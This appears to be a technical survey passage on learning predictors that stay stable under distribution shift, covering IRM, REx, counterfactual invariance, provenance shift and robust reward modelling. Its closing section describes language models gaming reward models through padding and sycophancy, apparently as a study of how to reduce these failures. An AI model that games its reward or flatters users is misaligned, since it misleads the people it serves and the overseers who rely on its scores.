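If the target equals a function of its causes plus noise, Y = g₀(X) + ε, and the noise is independent of g₀(X), then the causal predictor g₀ makes errors of the same average size whether it predicts a high value or a low one. The inputs may include effects of the target, as long as g₀ doesn't use them, and some hidden confounding is allowed. Giving more weight to cases with low predictions doesn't change the mean squared error of g₀, but it may change that of other predictors.

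A small example shows how it helps, though its predictions take only a few values and the theory requires them to vary continuously. Let X₁ and ε each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let Y = X₁ + ε, and let X₂ be a blood test that is positive only when Y is 2. A model trained in the ordinary way uses both inputs. It predicts Y perfectly when X₁ is +1, because the test then distinguishes 2 from 0. When X₁ is −1, the test is always negative, so the model predicts −1 and has a squared error of 1. Its average error is 0.5, but its error is 1 in a synthetic environment made up of the cases with the lowest predictions. A model that uses only the causal predictor, X₁, has an error of 1 in every synthetic environment.

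Yang and colleagues show that it is enough to check environments formed by keeping only the cases with predictions up to some threshold s. Write R for the squared error of a predictor g. The error is the same in all these environments if, for every s,

E[R · 1{g(X) ≤ s}] = E[R] · P(g(X) ≤ s)

where 1{g(X) ≤ s} equals 1 if the prediction is at most s and 0 otherwise. They square the difference between the two sides, average it over thresholds distributed like the predictions, and add λ times the result to the training error. A larger λ puts more pressure on the model to make equally large errors everywhere.

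Equal errors alone don't identify the causal predictor. In the pollutant example with normally distributed variables, X₁ and (X₁ + X₂)/2 each have an error that is independent of the prediction, so the penalty is zero for both. The penalised method would choose (X₁ + X₂)/2 because its error is lower. Yang and colleagues therefore add an orthogonality condition, under which the causal predictor has the lowest error of all predictors with constant error. This example violates that condition.

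The assumption of constant error can also fail. If outcomes are less predictable for sicker patients, the true causal predictor makes larger errors for them, and the penalty pushes the model away from that predictor. The paper includes a test of whether the data are compatible with constant error, but one dataset can't establish that the equation for Y is causal.

The method is also limited because reweighting by the inputs never changes the distribution of Y given X. For example, no synthetic environment contains the reversed assay. When the conditions for finding the causal predictor fail, the method can still protect against changes in how common high and low predictions are, but it has no similar guarantee against a change in an effect of the target.

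In simulations that satisfied the equation for Y, the method recovered the causal predictor and stayed accurate when the researchers intervened on the target's effects. They also combined it with DRIG, a method that penalises differences in error between real environments, and tested the combination on measurements of human cells with altered genes. The combination had the lowest worst-case error in most settings, but it used several observed environments, so this result is weaker evidence for what the method can do with one environment.

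### Learning from simulated drift

Another way to deal with the shortage of environments is to simulate them, as Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) do in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*. TabPFN is a neural network for data in tables. Its developers train it in advance on simulated datasets so that it learns a general procedure for making predictions from a table. A user then gives it a whole training set and the new cases, and it predicts the new cases' targets in a single pass, without further training.

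The drift-resilient version is for data that change over time. Each simulated dataset comes from a causal model, and a second causal model changes the parameters of the first. One dataset might resemble the pollutant example, but with a marker whose response to disease weakens each year. A network trained on many such cases could learn to rely less on a relation that has been changing, or to extrapolate the change. Subset search, by contrast, would have to reject a set of inputs whose relation to the target had clearly changed, even if the change was easy to predict.

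Helli and colleagues say that, before their work, no method for tabular data had consistently outperformed ordinary supervised learning under such shifts. They report that their method takes seconds on small and medium-sized datasets and needs no tuning. It doesn't identify stable inputs or have a guarantee like that of invariant causal prediction. Its usefulness depends on whether real changes resemble the simulated ones. If a laboratory switches assays overnight, there may also be no earlier drift for the method to learn from.

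## Learning stable features from images and other raw inputs

The subset tests of the previous section don't work on images. A 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph has 150,528 input values, too many to test every subset. A faster search wouldn't help much, because the same pixel can show part of a lung in one X-ray and a hospital's metal token in the next. Words in a medical record pose a similar problem, because "pneumonia" means something different after "no sign of".

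Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out that testing subsets of the inputs for stability fails whenever each input mixes stable and unstable information. Suppose X₁ is a cause and X₂ is an unstable effect, but the developer observes only O₁ = X₁ + X₂ and O₂ = X₁ − X₂. Both inputs contain some of X₂, so keeping either one or both gives an unstable predictor. But their average is X₁. The developer therefore has to compute new features from the raw inputs and test those for stability. This approach is called invariant representation learning, or causal representation learning when the aim is to recover the underlying causal variables.

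### Invariant risk minimisation

The best-known method is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). The paper's motivating example is a model that tells cows from camels. Green pasture is the background for 80% of the cows in photographs from one country and 90% in photographs from another. A model trained in the ordinary way on the pooled photographs can learn to label animals on green backgrounds as cows, and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. IRM keeps the two sets separate and uses the difference between 80% and 90% as evidence that the background is unreliable.

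The model has two parts. A representation Φ turns the raw input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. IRM looks for a representation on which a single classifier is the best possible one in every training environment. If Rᵉ is the error in environment e, the problem is to

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to w minimising Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, in every environment e

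The optimisation has two levels because each choice of Φ requires a separate minimisation in every environment. For squared error, the best classifier predicts the average target given the features, so the constraint means that E[Y | Φ(X) = h] is the same in every environment for each feature value h that occurs in all of them.

### A linear example

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with the same equations as the pollutant example, Y = X₁ + ε and X₂ = Y + η, where X₁ is exposure, Y is disease severity and X₂ is a blood marker. This time X₁ and ε share a variance σ² that differs between environments, while η always has variance 1. Least squares on both inputs gives X₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). Take one town where σ² is 1 and another where it is 4:

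| Inputs | Best predictor, variance 1 | Error | Best predictor, variance 4 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | X₁ | 1 | X₁ | 4 |
| X₂ | 0.67 X₂ | 0.67 | 0.89 X₂ | 0.89 |
| X₁ and X₂ | ½ X₁ + ½ X₂ | 0.5 | ⅕ X₁ + ⅘ X₂ | 0.8 |

In the second town, exposure leaves more of the disease unexplained, so the marker should get more weight. Only the predictor based on X₁ has the same weight in both towns.

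Other methods do not find this predictor. Ordinary training on equal amounts of data from each town gives weights of 2/7 and 5/7. Minimising the worst training error gives 1/5 and 4/5, the best weights for the second town. Invariant causal prediction rejects every set of variables, including {X₁}, because it also requires the errors to have the same variance in both towns. IRM allows the amount of noise to differ between towns, as long as the best predictor stays the same.

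### The gradient penalty

The two-level problem is too hard to solve directly for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty. They use the slope of the error, which is zero when w is the best classifier and changes smoothly around that point. The distance between w and the best classifier in each environment would work less well, because as the representation shrinks X₂ towards zero, least squares enlarges the weight on it to compensate, so the distance doesn't shrink gradually.

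They also fix w at the number 1, because otherwise the model could shrink the penalty by scaling Φ down and w up without changing any prediction. The representation then makes the whole prediction by itself, and the objective becomes

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

The slope shows whether multiplying every prediction by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the error in that environment. The pooled predictor fails this check because its best multiplier is 0.85 in the first town and 1.05 in the second. The best multiplier for X₁ is 1 in both towns.

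In this example, the penalty singles out X₁ almost completely. For a predictor aX₁ + bX₂, the slope in a town with variance v is zero when

v · [(a + b)(a + b − 1) + b(b − 1)] + b² = 0

With one town, infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this equation. For it to hold at both v = 1 and v = 4, the bracket and b² must both be zero, so b = 0 and a is either 0 or 1. The predictor is then either always zero (a = 0) or X₁ (a = 1), and X₁ has the lower error.

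X₁ has a lower objective value than the pooled predictor only when λ is above about 4.8, because the errors of X₁ in the two towns add up to 5, compared with 1.43 for the pooled predictor. With a neural network, the penalty is also non-convex, so training can reach different solutions depending on the initial weights.

### Risk extrapolation

Several successors to IRM impose a stronger condition. According to Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, these methods aim to keep the whole distribution of the target given the features the same, and not only its average. One of them is risk extrapolation (REx), which Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020. It adds a penalty on the variance of the errors across environments:

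Σₑ Rᵉ + β · Var(R¹, R², …)

This works if the target is equally noisy everywhere. For example, if only the marker's own noise η differs between the towns, any predictor that gives the marker some weight has errors that differ between them, so a strong penalty removes the marker and leaves X₁.

In the example above, the same penalty has the opposite effect. The error of X₁ is 1 in one town and 4 in the other, so REx penalises the causal predictor. For weights a and b, the error is

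v · [(a + b − 1)² + (b − 1)²] + b²

which is the same in both towns only if a = 0 and b = 1. That predictor is the marker alone, with an error of 1 in both. REx therefore prefers X₂ to X₁ on both average error and equality of errors. If a third town has variance 1 and uses the reversed assay, where X₂ = −Y + η, the error of this predictor is 9, while the error of X₁ is still 1.

A developer choosing between the two penalties therefore has to judge whether the target is harder to predict in some environments for reasons unrelated to spurious correlations. This is probably true of hospitals with different mixes of patients.

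### The coloured-digits experiment

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on coloured versions of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They built the data in three steps.

1. Label each image 0 if the digit is between 0 and 4, and 1 if it is between 5 and 9.
2. Flip the label in 25% of cases, so that even a perfect reader of digits is right only 75% of the time.
3. Colour the image red or green to match the final label, with exceptions in 20% of cases in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

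Colour alone therefore predicts the label correctly in 80% and 90% of training cases, but only 10% of test cases. The average accuracies over ten runs were as follows.

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

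This was an important early demonstration that a neural network could learn to ignore a feature without being told which one. But the researchers designed the data so that colour was more informative than shape, and colour was the only thing that varied. They also acknowledge that methods which match the distribution of features within each class could in principle do as well, because the mix of digits is the same in every environment. When Lu and colleagues ran IRM on their version of the data, its test accuracy varied considerably across runs, with a mean of 62.8% and a standard deviation of 9.6 points.

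### How many environments the linear case needs

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a linear representation that is stable across enough training environments is stable across all the environments considered. With d inputs and a representation of rank r (roughly, one that keeps r separate features), about d − r + d/r environments are enough if they differ sufficiently. For 100 inputs and ten features, that is 100 environments.

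Rosenfeld and colleagues studied how many training environments are necessary for invariant risk minimization (IRM) to exclude unstable features. In their model, a label of +1 or −1 generates invariant features, whose relationship to the label is the same in every environment, and d_e environmental features, whose averages for a given label differ between environments. The developer sees only a mixture of these features. If the mixture is linear and the number of environments E is greater than d_e, every useful representation that meets IRM's constraint ignores the environmental features. If E is at most d_e and the environments' averages are linearly independent, some representation that uses environmental features also meets the constraint and has a lower error than the best invariant predictor.

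For example, suppose two environmental features have averages of 2y and 1y in the first environment and 1y and 2y in the second, where y is the label, and both have variance 1. Neither feature is stable, but their sum averages 3y in both environments, so the same classifier on the sum is optimal in both. If the classes are equally common and the only invariant feature averages y with variance 1, the invariant feature gives 84% accuracy and the sum gives 98%. IRM therefore favors using the sum, which improves accuracy without violating its invariance condition. In a new environment where both correlations reverse, a classifier that uses only the sum is right 2% of the time.

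A third training environment with averages of 3y and 1y would expose the problem, because the sum would average 4y there, but one with averages of 1.5y and 1.5y would not. The coloured digits were an easy case because they had two environments and only one environmental feature. An X-ray may contain dozens of traces of the hospital where it was taken, and few developers have data from dozens of hospitals.

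### Nonlinear representations and ways around the penalty

Extra training environments offer less protection when the representation is nonlinear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that nearly satisfies IRM's penalty but isn't stable. It uses only the invariant features when a case's environmental features fall inside a ball around the average for one of the training environments. For all other cases, it uses all the features, as an ordinarily trained predictor would.

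When there are many environmental features, nearly all the training cases fall inside the balls. With 100 features and one choice of radius, fewer than four cases in a million fall outside, so the penalty is tiny. The average error can even be slightly lower than that of the best invariant predictor, because the extra information reduces error on the few cases outside. But if a new environment's averages are far from those seen in training, almost all its cases fall outside the balls, where the predictor behaves like an ordinarily trained one. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough, it is wrong at least about 97.5% of the time. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that the same construction also works against REx and similar methods.

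This proves that a bad predictor can satisfy IRM's objective, but it doesn't prove that training will find one. A network would have to learn an unusual rule to match the construction exactly. Still, more data from the same few environments would not fix the objective in practice, because the number of samples needed to tell the two predictors apart grows exponentially with d_e.

*Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes an easier way around the penalty. The constraint compares environments only at feature values that occur in all of them. If a network learns features that reveal the environment, no feature value occurs in more than one environment, so the constraint has nothing to compare.

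In the chest X-ray data from the first section, a network could recognise the hospital and predict that hospital's pneumonia rate for every patient. Multiplying these predictions by any number other than 1 would increase the error at both hospitals, so the gradient penalty is zero. REx would penalise this predictor for its unequal errors, but it could also penalise a good predictor, because squared error tends to be larger at a hospital where about a third of the X-rays show pneumonia than at one where one in a hundred does.

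Guo and colleagues demonstrated the failure with a harder set of coloured digits. Label 1 made up 90% of one training environment and 10% of the other, so the environment predicted the label better than the digit's shape did, which again matched the label 75% of the time. Images with label 1 were mostly green in the first environment and mostly blue in the second, and those with label 0 were mostly red in both. IRM's test accuracy dropped sharply once these colour associations held in more than 75% of cases. Balancing the two labels within each environment didn't prevent the drop.

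Their remedy adds a second penalty that makes the features of each class have similar distributions in every environment, so that the environments overlap again. They report that this improves accuracy considerably on this dataset. However, the method relies on each class looking much the same in every environment. If one hospital's pneumonia patients are sicker than another's, the features that show severity should differ between the hospitals, and the extra penalty would make the network less likely to use them.

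### Recovering the hidden causes first

Lu and colleagues address the lack of guarantees for the nonlinear case by trying to recover the variables behind the image before choosing which ones to use for prediction. Their method, invariant causal representation learning (iCaRL), has three phases.

1. Train a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks of which one compresses each image into a few numbers and the other rebuilds the image from them. An ordinary autoencoder may mix shape and colour in every number. This one also uses the label and the environment, and how the numbers vary with these two helps to separate them.
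2. Test which of the recovered variables are causes of the target. Two causes of the same target become more dependent once the target is known, because the target is a collider between them.
3. Train a classifier on the causes alone. For a new image, search for the hidden variables that would best reproduce it, and use the ones identified as causes.

Lu and colleagues prove that with unlimited data this gives the best possible predictor across all the environments considered. The proof assumes that there are no hidden confounders, that hidden variables produce images in the same way in every environment, that different hidden variables never produce the same image, and that only the noise in the target's mechanism can change. It also assumes that the hidden variables follow a broad but specific family of distributions, and that the data contain enough combinations of label and environment.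 With ten hidden variables, the theorem requires at least 21 combinations. The coloured-digit experiment used to illustrate the guarantee has only four, from two labels and two training environments, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

The method still did well there, reaching 68.8% test accuracy, compared with 71.4% for ordinary training on grey images. On VLCS, a set of 10,729 photographs from four sources, it scored 81.8%, compared with 78.1% for IRM and 77.4% for ordinary training.

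The simulated regressions are less encouraging. Their inputs were built from one cause and one effect of the target, and the effect became much noisier at test time. When a neural network scrambled these two variables into ten inputs, the mean squared error was 28 for iCaRL, 150 for IRM and 221 for ordinary training. Always predicting the target's average would have given an error of about 1, since the target's variance was 1. When the variables were unscrambled or only mixed linearly, iCaRL's test error was about 1, while IRM and ordinary training had almost no error.

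The usefulness of a predictor restricted to causes also depends on what the label records. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that when people label images, the image causes the label. If a radiologist's report supplies the label, cloudy areas in the lung are among its causes, and iCaRL could keep them. If the label comes from a biopsy or laboratory test, the cloudy areas are effects of the disease, and iCaRL would discard them along with the traces of the hospital. Lu and colleagues instead hold that hidden factors cause both image and label. For a laboratory diagnosis, that still leaves open whether the cloudy areas are among those factors. IRM does not require features to be causes of the target, so it can keep an effect whose relation to the target is the same in all the training environments.

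### Learning the strength of the penalty

Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, keep IRM's objective but set λ differently. They build on a result that IRM's penalty is, under some conditions, a form of total variation. Total variation measures how much a function changes over its whole range, and engineers use it to remove noise from images without blurring the edges. Here the function is the error, which changes as the classifier varies.

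They accept that such methods can't in general protect against new environments without further conditions, because the training environments may be too alike and a fixed λ may be too inflexible. They use a second neural network to set λ according to the current representation. Training alternates between the two networks. The main one is updated to reduce the error plus the penalty, and the second is updated to increase the penalty.

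One of their theorems shows that any solution to this contest is a "semi-Nash equilibrium", in which λ is the worst possible for the chosen representation and the representation is the best one given that λ will be chosen this way. The theorem assumes that the functions are continuous and the parameters bounded. The second network can always increase a positive penalty by raising λ, so an exact solution would set λ as high as the bounds allow. The other theorem shows that training converges if the steps shrink fast enough. But steps that shrink this fast add up to a finite distance, so the parameters would converge even if they had not reached an equilibrium. Neither theorem shows that the resulting predictor is stable in a new environment.

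Wang and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets and found that it improved on the corresponding fixed-λ versions in all of them. In one test, models trained on the prices of homes built between 1900 and 1950 predicted prices for homes built in the following 50 years. The mean squared error fell from 0.459 with the original IRM to 0.355. In another, models trained without African data identified land cover from satellite data, and accuracy rose from 64.7% to 67.1%. That gain is only slightly larger than the variation between runs. The comparisons also leave out ordinary training, so they don't show whether using IRM helped at all.

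Each of these replies adds an assumption to IRM or changes its penalty. None is likely to work on every task. Arjovsky (2019) writes in his thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, that no general method exists, because assumptions that suit one task are false in another.

### What a robust agent must have learned

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) assumes that an agent already copes with distribution shifts and works out what it must have learned. An agent here is any system that makes decisions to achieve a high score, so a predictor counts if its predictions are the decisions and its accuracy is the score. For each shift, the agent has a decision rule suited to that shift.

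Their theorem covers tasks where the decision doesn't affect the other variables that determine the score, and where the best decision depends on the shift. Suppose the agent decides optimally under every intervention on a single variable and every random mixture of such interventions. Then, except in rare special cases, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that influence the score. A nearly optimal agent's decisions are enough to reconstruct an approximate model, which becomes more accurate as the decisions improve.

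The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a system decides whether to treat patients for a disease. It gains one point for treating someone who has the disease, loses one for treating someone who doesn't, and scores zero for not treating. An observer wants to know the disease rate p if everyone is exposed to a pollutant. The observer considers a series of shifts in which everyone is exposed but an outside intervention prevents the disease in a randomly chosen fraction q of people. The expected score for treating is then

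(1 − q)(2p − 1) − q

An optimal system stops treating when this falls below zero. If it stops at q = 37.5%, then p must be 80%. If the observer repeats the procedure for an unexposed population, a different rate would show that exposure affects the disease. A system that always decides correctly must therefore have this causal information in some form, even if nobody designed it to represent causes.

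The theorem assumes a robust agent and doesn't specify an objective, training data or number of environments that would produce one. It also requires the agent to make good decisions under a huge range of shifts, including interventions that no hospital has ever recorded, so a model that does well in five hospitals may not have learned a causal model.

The theorem also does not mean that every stable predictor contains a full causal model, because Richens and Everitt's agent can change its decision rule for each shift, whereas a stable predictor applies the same rule everywhere. In the pollutant example, predicting severity from X₁ is safe however the marker changes and requires no knowledge of how the marker works. A system would need that knowledge to make the best use of the marker under every assay.

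## Making a model ignore a named attribute

Invariant risk minimisation and related methods compare several environments to find unreliable features. Often the designer already knows which attributes should not matter. For example, a diagnosis should not depend on which hospital wrote the patient's notes, and an answer should not score higher merely for being long. If the training data record such an attribute, data from a single environment can be enough to train the model to ignore it.

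Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from a common way of testing language models, which is to change something irrelevant in a text and see whether the prediction changes. A model that judges restaurant reviews should give the same verdict on "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food". Write Z for the attribute and X(z) for the text as it would have been if the attribute had been z and nothing else had been different. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

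f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

Nobody can directly check whether a predictor is counterfactually invariant, because each note comes from one hospital and the note another hospital would have written does not exist. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive conditions, which they call signatures, that every counterfactually invariant predictor must meet and that researchers can test with ordinary data.

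### Two signatures

A counterfactually invariant predictor can use only W, the part of the text that the attribute doesn't affect. Whether W is associated with the attribute in the data depends on the direction of causation between text and target.

Suppose the target causes the text, as when a disease Y leads a doctor to write down certain findings. One hospital sees more of the disease than another, so hospital and disease are associated. Every path from W to the hospital passes through the disease, and conditioning on the disease closes it. Predictions must therefore be independent of the hospital among patients who have the disease, and also among those who don't:

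f(X) ⊥ Z | Y

They need not be independent of the hospital overall, since a hospital with more disease should get more positive predictions.

Now suppose the text causes the target. Readers vote on whether a product review is helpful, and the attribute is the reviewer's sentiment. People who review books may be more cheerful than people who review clothes, and readers of book reviews may also vote more generously. Product type is then a confounder, and the path is W → votes ← product type → sentiment. Votes are a collider on this path, so it is closed, and predictions must be independent of sentiment outright:

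f(X) ⊥ Z

The path is open among reviews that readers found helpful. In this group, negative reviews are more likely to be detailed because their product type contributed less to readers finding them helpful.

This second result requires that nobody selected the data by votes and sentiment together. If such selection is the only source of the association, the condition given the target applies again, as long as the rest of the text gives no further information about the votes once W and the sentiment are known.

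In fairness research, where the attribute Z might be sex or race, a model satisfies demographic parity if its predictions are independent of Z, and equalised odds if they are independent of Z given the target.

### What the wrong condition costs

The two conditions are generally incompatible, so a designer has to choose. Invented figures show what a wrong choice does.

Two hospitals supply equal numbers of notes. At hospital A, 80% of patients have a disease, and at hospital B, 20% do. At both hospitals, a certain finding appears in the notes of 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it. In a separate task, half of all reviews are detailed and half are enthusiastic, independently of each other. Readers find 90% of detailed enthusiastic reviews helpful, 70% of detailed critical ones, 30% of short enthusiastic ones and 10% of short critical ones. Product type explains the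 apparent effect of enthusiasm. The highest accuracy a yes-or-no predictor can reach under each condition is as follows.

| Condition imposed | Notes (target causes text) | Reviews (text causes target) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the attribute given the target | 90% | 78% |
| Independent of the attribute outright | 67% | 80% |

A model that uses only the finding classifies 90% of the patients correctly. It flags 74% of the notes from A and 26% of those from B, which violates the outright condition. To flag half the notes at each hospital, a model would have to leave about a third of A's notes with the finding unflagged and flag about a third of B's notes without it. Such a model would treat the same finding differently depending on the hospital, which is what the designer wanted to prevent. The wrong condition reduces accuracy less in the reviews, but the best rule that satisfies it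 still treats equally detailed reviews differently depending on their sentiment.

### The penalty

To enforce a condition, Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the training error. For the outright condition and an attribute with two values, the objective is

training error + λ · MMD( P(f(X) | Z = 0), P(f(X) | Z = 1) )

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two distributions and is zero only if they are the same. Comparing average predictions is not enough, because a model can have the same average at two hospitals while predicting 50% for everyone at one and either 0% or 100% at the other. For the condition given the target, the developer computes the MMD separately for each value of the target and adds the results.

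In one experiment, Veitch and colleagues attached one of two meaningless suffixes to common words in Amazon reviews, turning "the" into "thexxxxx", for example. The suffix was associated with the star rating that the model had to predict. Because the rating causes the text here, in theory the model's predictions should be independent of the suffix among reviews with the same rating. With a penalty for violating that condition, swapping the suffixes changed the predicted label in only 1.4% of reviews, with little effect on accuracy. With a penalty for any association between predictions and suffix, regardless of rating, the best result was 2.8%, and accuracy dropped badly when the penalty was strong enough.

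They then used the sentiment of real reviews as the attribute. One model predicted helpfulness votes, which the text causes, and another predicted whether the product was an item of clothing, which causes the text. They set how strongly sentiment was associated with each outcome, then varied this in the test data. As the association reversed, the accuracy of ordinary models fell sharply, and in the votes task it became worse than chance. The matching penalty gave the best results under these shifts but somewhat reduced accuracy on data like the training data. The outright penalty made the clothing model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than using no penalty did, much as in the hospital example.

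Veitch and colleagues also prove that the invariant predictor with the lowest training error is still the best invariant predictor at deployment, provided that only the non-causal association between attribute and target changes, while the causal relations and the overall frequency of the target stay the same. When the text causes the target, the proof needs further assumptions, for example that a confounder's effect on the target simply adds to the effect of the text.

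A predictor that isn't invariant may still be better than an invariant one in every environment. Suppose reviewers write "not one laugh" only in bad reviews of comedies. The phrase always indicates a bad review, but the film's genre affects whether it appears, so an invariant predictor has to ignore it.

### Why passing is not enough

A model can satisfy the right condition and still depend on the attribute in every case, because the signatures describe whole distributions, while counterfactual invariance is about individual cases. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives an example, adapted here to hospitals. Suppose the patients at each hospital are split evenly between two groups. A model flags patients in the first group only if their notes come from hospital A, and patients in the second only if their notes come from hospital B. It flags 50% of patients at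 each hospital, so its predictions are independent of the hospital. Yet moving any patient to the other hospital would reverse the prediction.

Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions limits how often a yes-or-no prediction would change with the attribute. They also show that when all the variables are discrete, almost every causal model allows only invariant predictors that use inputs the attribute does not affect. If the attribute affects every input, an invariant predictor has to give everybody the same answer. Exceptions require effects that cancel exactly.

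These results show what can happen, and the penalty did reduce sensitivity in the experiments with reviews. But a low penalty doesn't guarantee that a model is insensitive to the attribute. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for a method that derives the required independences from a causal graph. A predictor that violates them will do worse in some environment that the graph allows, but a predictor that satisfies them has not necessarily found the causal features.

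Edited examples avoid this gap because they supply both versions of the same case. A developer can swap male and female names, change the style of an image with a generative model, or pay people to rewrite texts. The developer can then add the edited cases to the training data (counterfactual data augmentation) or penalise the model when its predictions for the two versions differ. Both methods enforce the definition directly, so the developer doesn't have to choose between the two signatures.

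Making faithful edits is the hard part. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review than the same person would in a bad mood, so swapping the adjectives may not produce the review that person would have written. A model trained on reviews with swapped adjectives can still pick up sentiment from the rest of the text. Veitch and colleagues used such swaps only for testing.

Another kind of edit changes just enough of a text to change its correct label, so that the unchanged words can't explain the difference. Veitch and colleagues cite two 2020 papers with mixed results for these edits. Teney and colleagues reported better accuracy on new kinds of data, while Huang, Liu and Bowman found that adding edited examples did not improve generalisation.

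### Notes from different sources

Many medical datasets combine notes from several sources, and the rate of the target often differs between them, as it did between the hospitals in the chest X-ray study. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) defines provenance shift as a change in P(Y | Z), where Z is the data source and affects both the text and the target Y. For example, a site may first supply notes from patients it chose because they were likely to abuse drugs, and later from all its patients. A model that recognises the site's style will then overestimate drug abuse there.

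Their toolkit creates such shifts by resampling existing data. It measures the association between source and label as

log α = log [ P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) / P(Y = 1 | Z = 0) ]

The two sources are equally common, and so are the two labels. In training, log α is −0.6, so about 20% of cases from one source and 80% from the other are positive. Across the test sets, log α ranges from −1 to 1. The main test set uses 0.6, which swaps the two rates. Tan and colleagues score each model by its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any of the four combinations of source and label.

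These are some of the results on the main test set, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Drug abuse | Death in hospital | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Downsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Upsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| IRM | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| MMD penalty | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| DANN | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
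| CDANN | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

Downsampling discards cases until source and label are no longer associated, and upsampling repeats the rarer cases instead. Once the association is gone, recognising the source no longer helps the model in training. Both did better than the more complicated methods, even though downsampling has to discard about 60% of the training data to balance the four groups in this design.

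DANN and CDANN train a second network to predict the source from the model's features, and train the model to make those predictions fail. CDANN also conditions on the label, as it should in theory for this problem, but it did no better than DANN. A correct condition may therefore help little if training doesn't enforce it.

Accuracy on data like the training data did not predict which runs of the same model would stay accurate under the shift. But worst-group accuracy changed almost linearly with log α, which explained 86% to 97% of its variation in the three datasets. Tan and colleagues suggest measuring this relationship before deployment and then tracking log α in incoming data, though the tracking requires at least some labels.

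The tests suited downsampling because they involved one attribute with two values, recorded for every training case, and had enough examples of each combination of source and label. With hundreds of rare sources, balancing could leave very few cases, and a continuous attribute such as pollution has no natural groups to balance. The tests also covered only one direction of shift.

### Reward models

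The length of an answer is an attribute of this kind, and it matters in the training of chatbots. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model learns from these choices to give each answer a score r, so that the probability of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Further training then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If people mostly preferred the longer answer, perhaps because it was more complete, the reward model may learn to reward length itself. The language model can then raise its score by padding its answers, an example of reward hacking. Padding also weakens the link between length and quality that held in the original comparisons.

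In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) apply the MMD penalty to reward models. They sort answers into bins by length, or by another attribute that should not matter, and penalise differences in the distribution of scores between every pair of bins. In their causal graph the text causes the human preference, so they start with the outright condition. They also test a conditional version, which applies the penalty separately to the preferred and the rejected answers. Edited examples would be hard to use here, because it is difficult to shorten a 100-word answer to 50 words without changing anything else.

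Their test for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right, used questions in which the user suggests an answer. They added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer 80% of the time and to the rejected answer the other 20%. After RLHF with an ordinary reward model, all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase for 92.67% of the test prompts. The outright penalty reduced this to 62.64%, and the conditional penalty reduced it to 19.78%.

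The conditional version's success fits the theory, because whether the researchers added the phrase depended on which answer was preferred. The measure is lenient, though, since a prompt with the phrase in 49 of its 50 answers doesn't count. It also covers only one fixed phrase, and a model can flatter people in many other ways.

When the attribute was length, both versions won more comparisons against the starting model than an ordinary reward model with a direct length penalty did. A stronger MMD penalty also made the reward model rank shorter answers higher.

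Neither version was best in every test. In another test, the researchers filtered reviews so that every positive one mentioned a particular concept, such as food, and trained models to classify the reviews as positive or negative. On restaurant reviews that mentioned the concept, average accuracy was 70% with the ordinary reward model and 99% with the conditional penalty. On film reviews, the conditional penalty reduced the measured bias but lowered accuracy from 74% to 58%, whereas the outright penalty raised accuracy to 88%. A developer who doesn't know which causal structure applies would have to try both versions on data where the attribute's association with the label differs from that in the training data.

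### Separating causes without naming the attribute

A developer may not foresee every way a language model could exploit its reward. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes CausalRM, which does not require the developer to name an attribute. CausalRM splits the language model's internal summary of an answer into a "causal" part of 128 numbers and a "non-causal" part of 512.

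The score depends only on the causal part. A second network is trained to predict human preferences from the non-causal part, and training removes the information that makes this possible. A third component rebuilds the original summary from both parts, which makes the model less likely to discard information. A further penalty limits how much information each part can carry.

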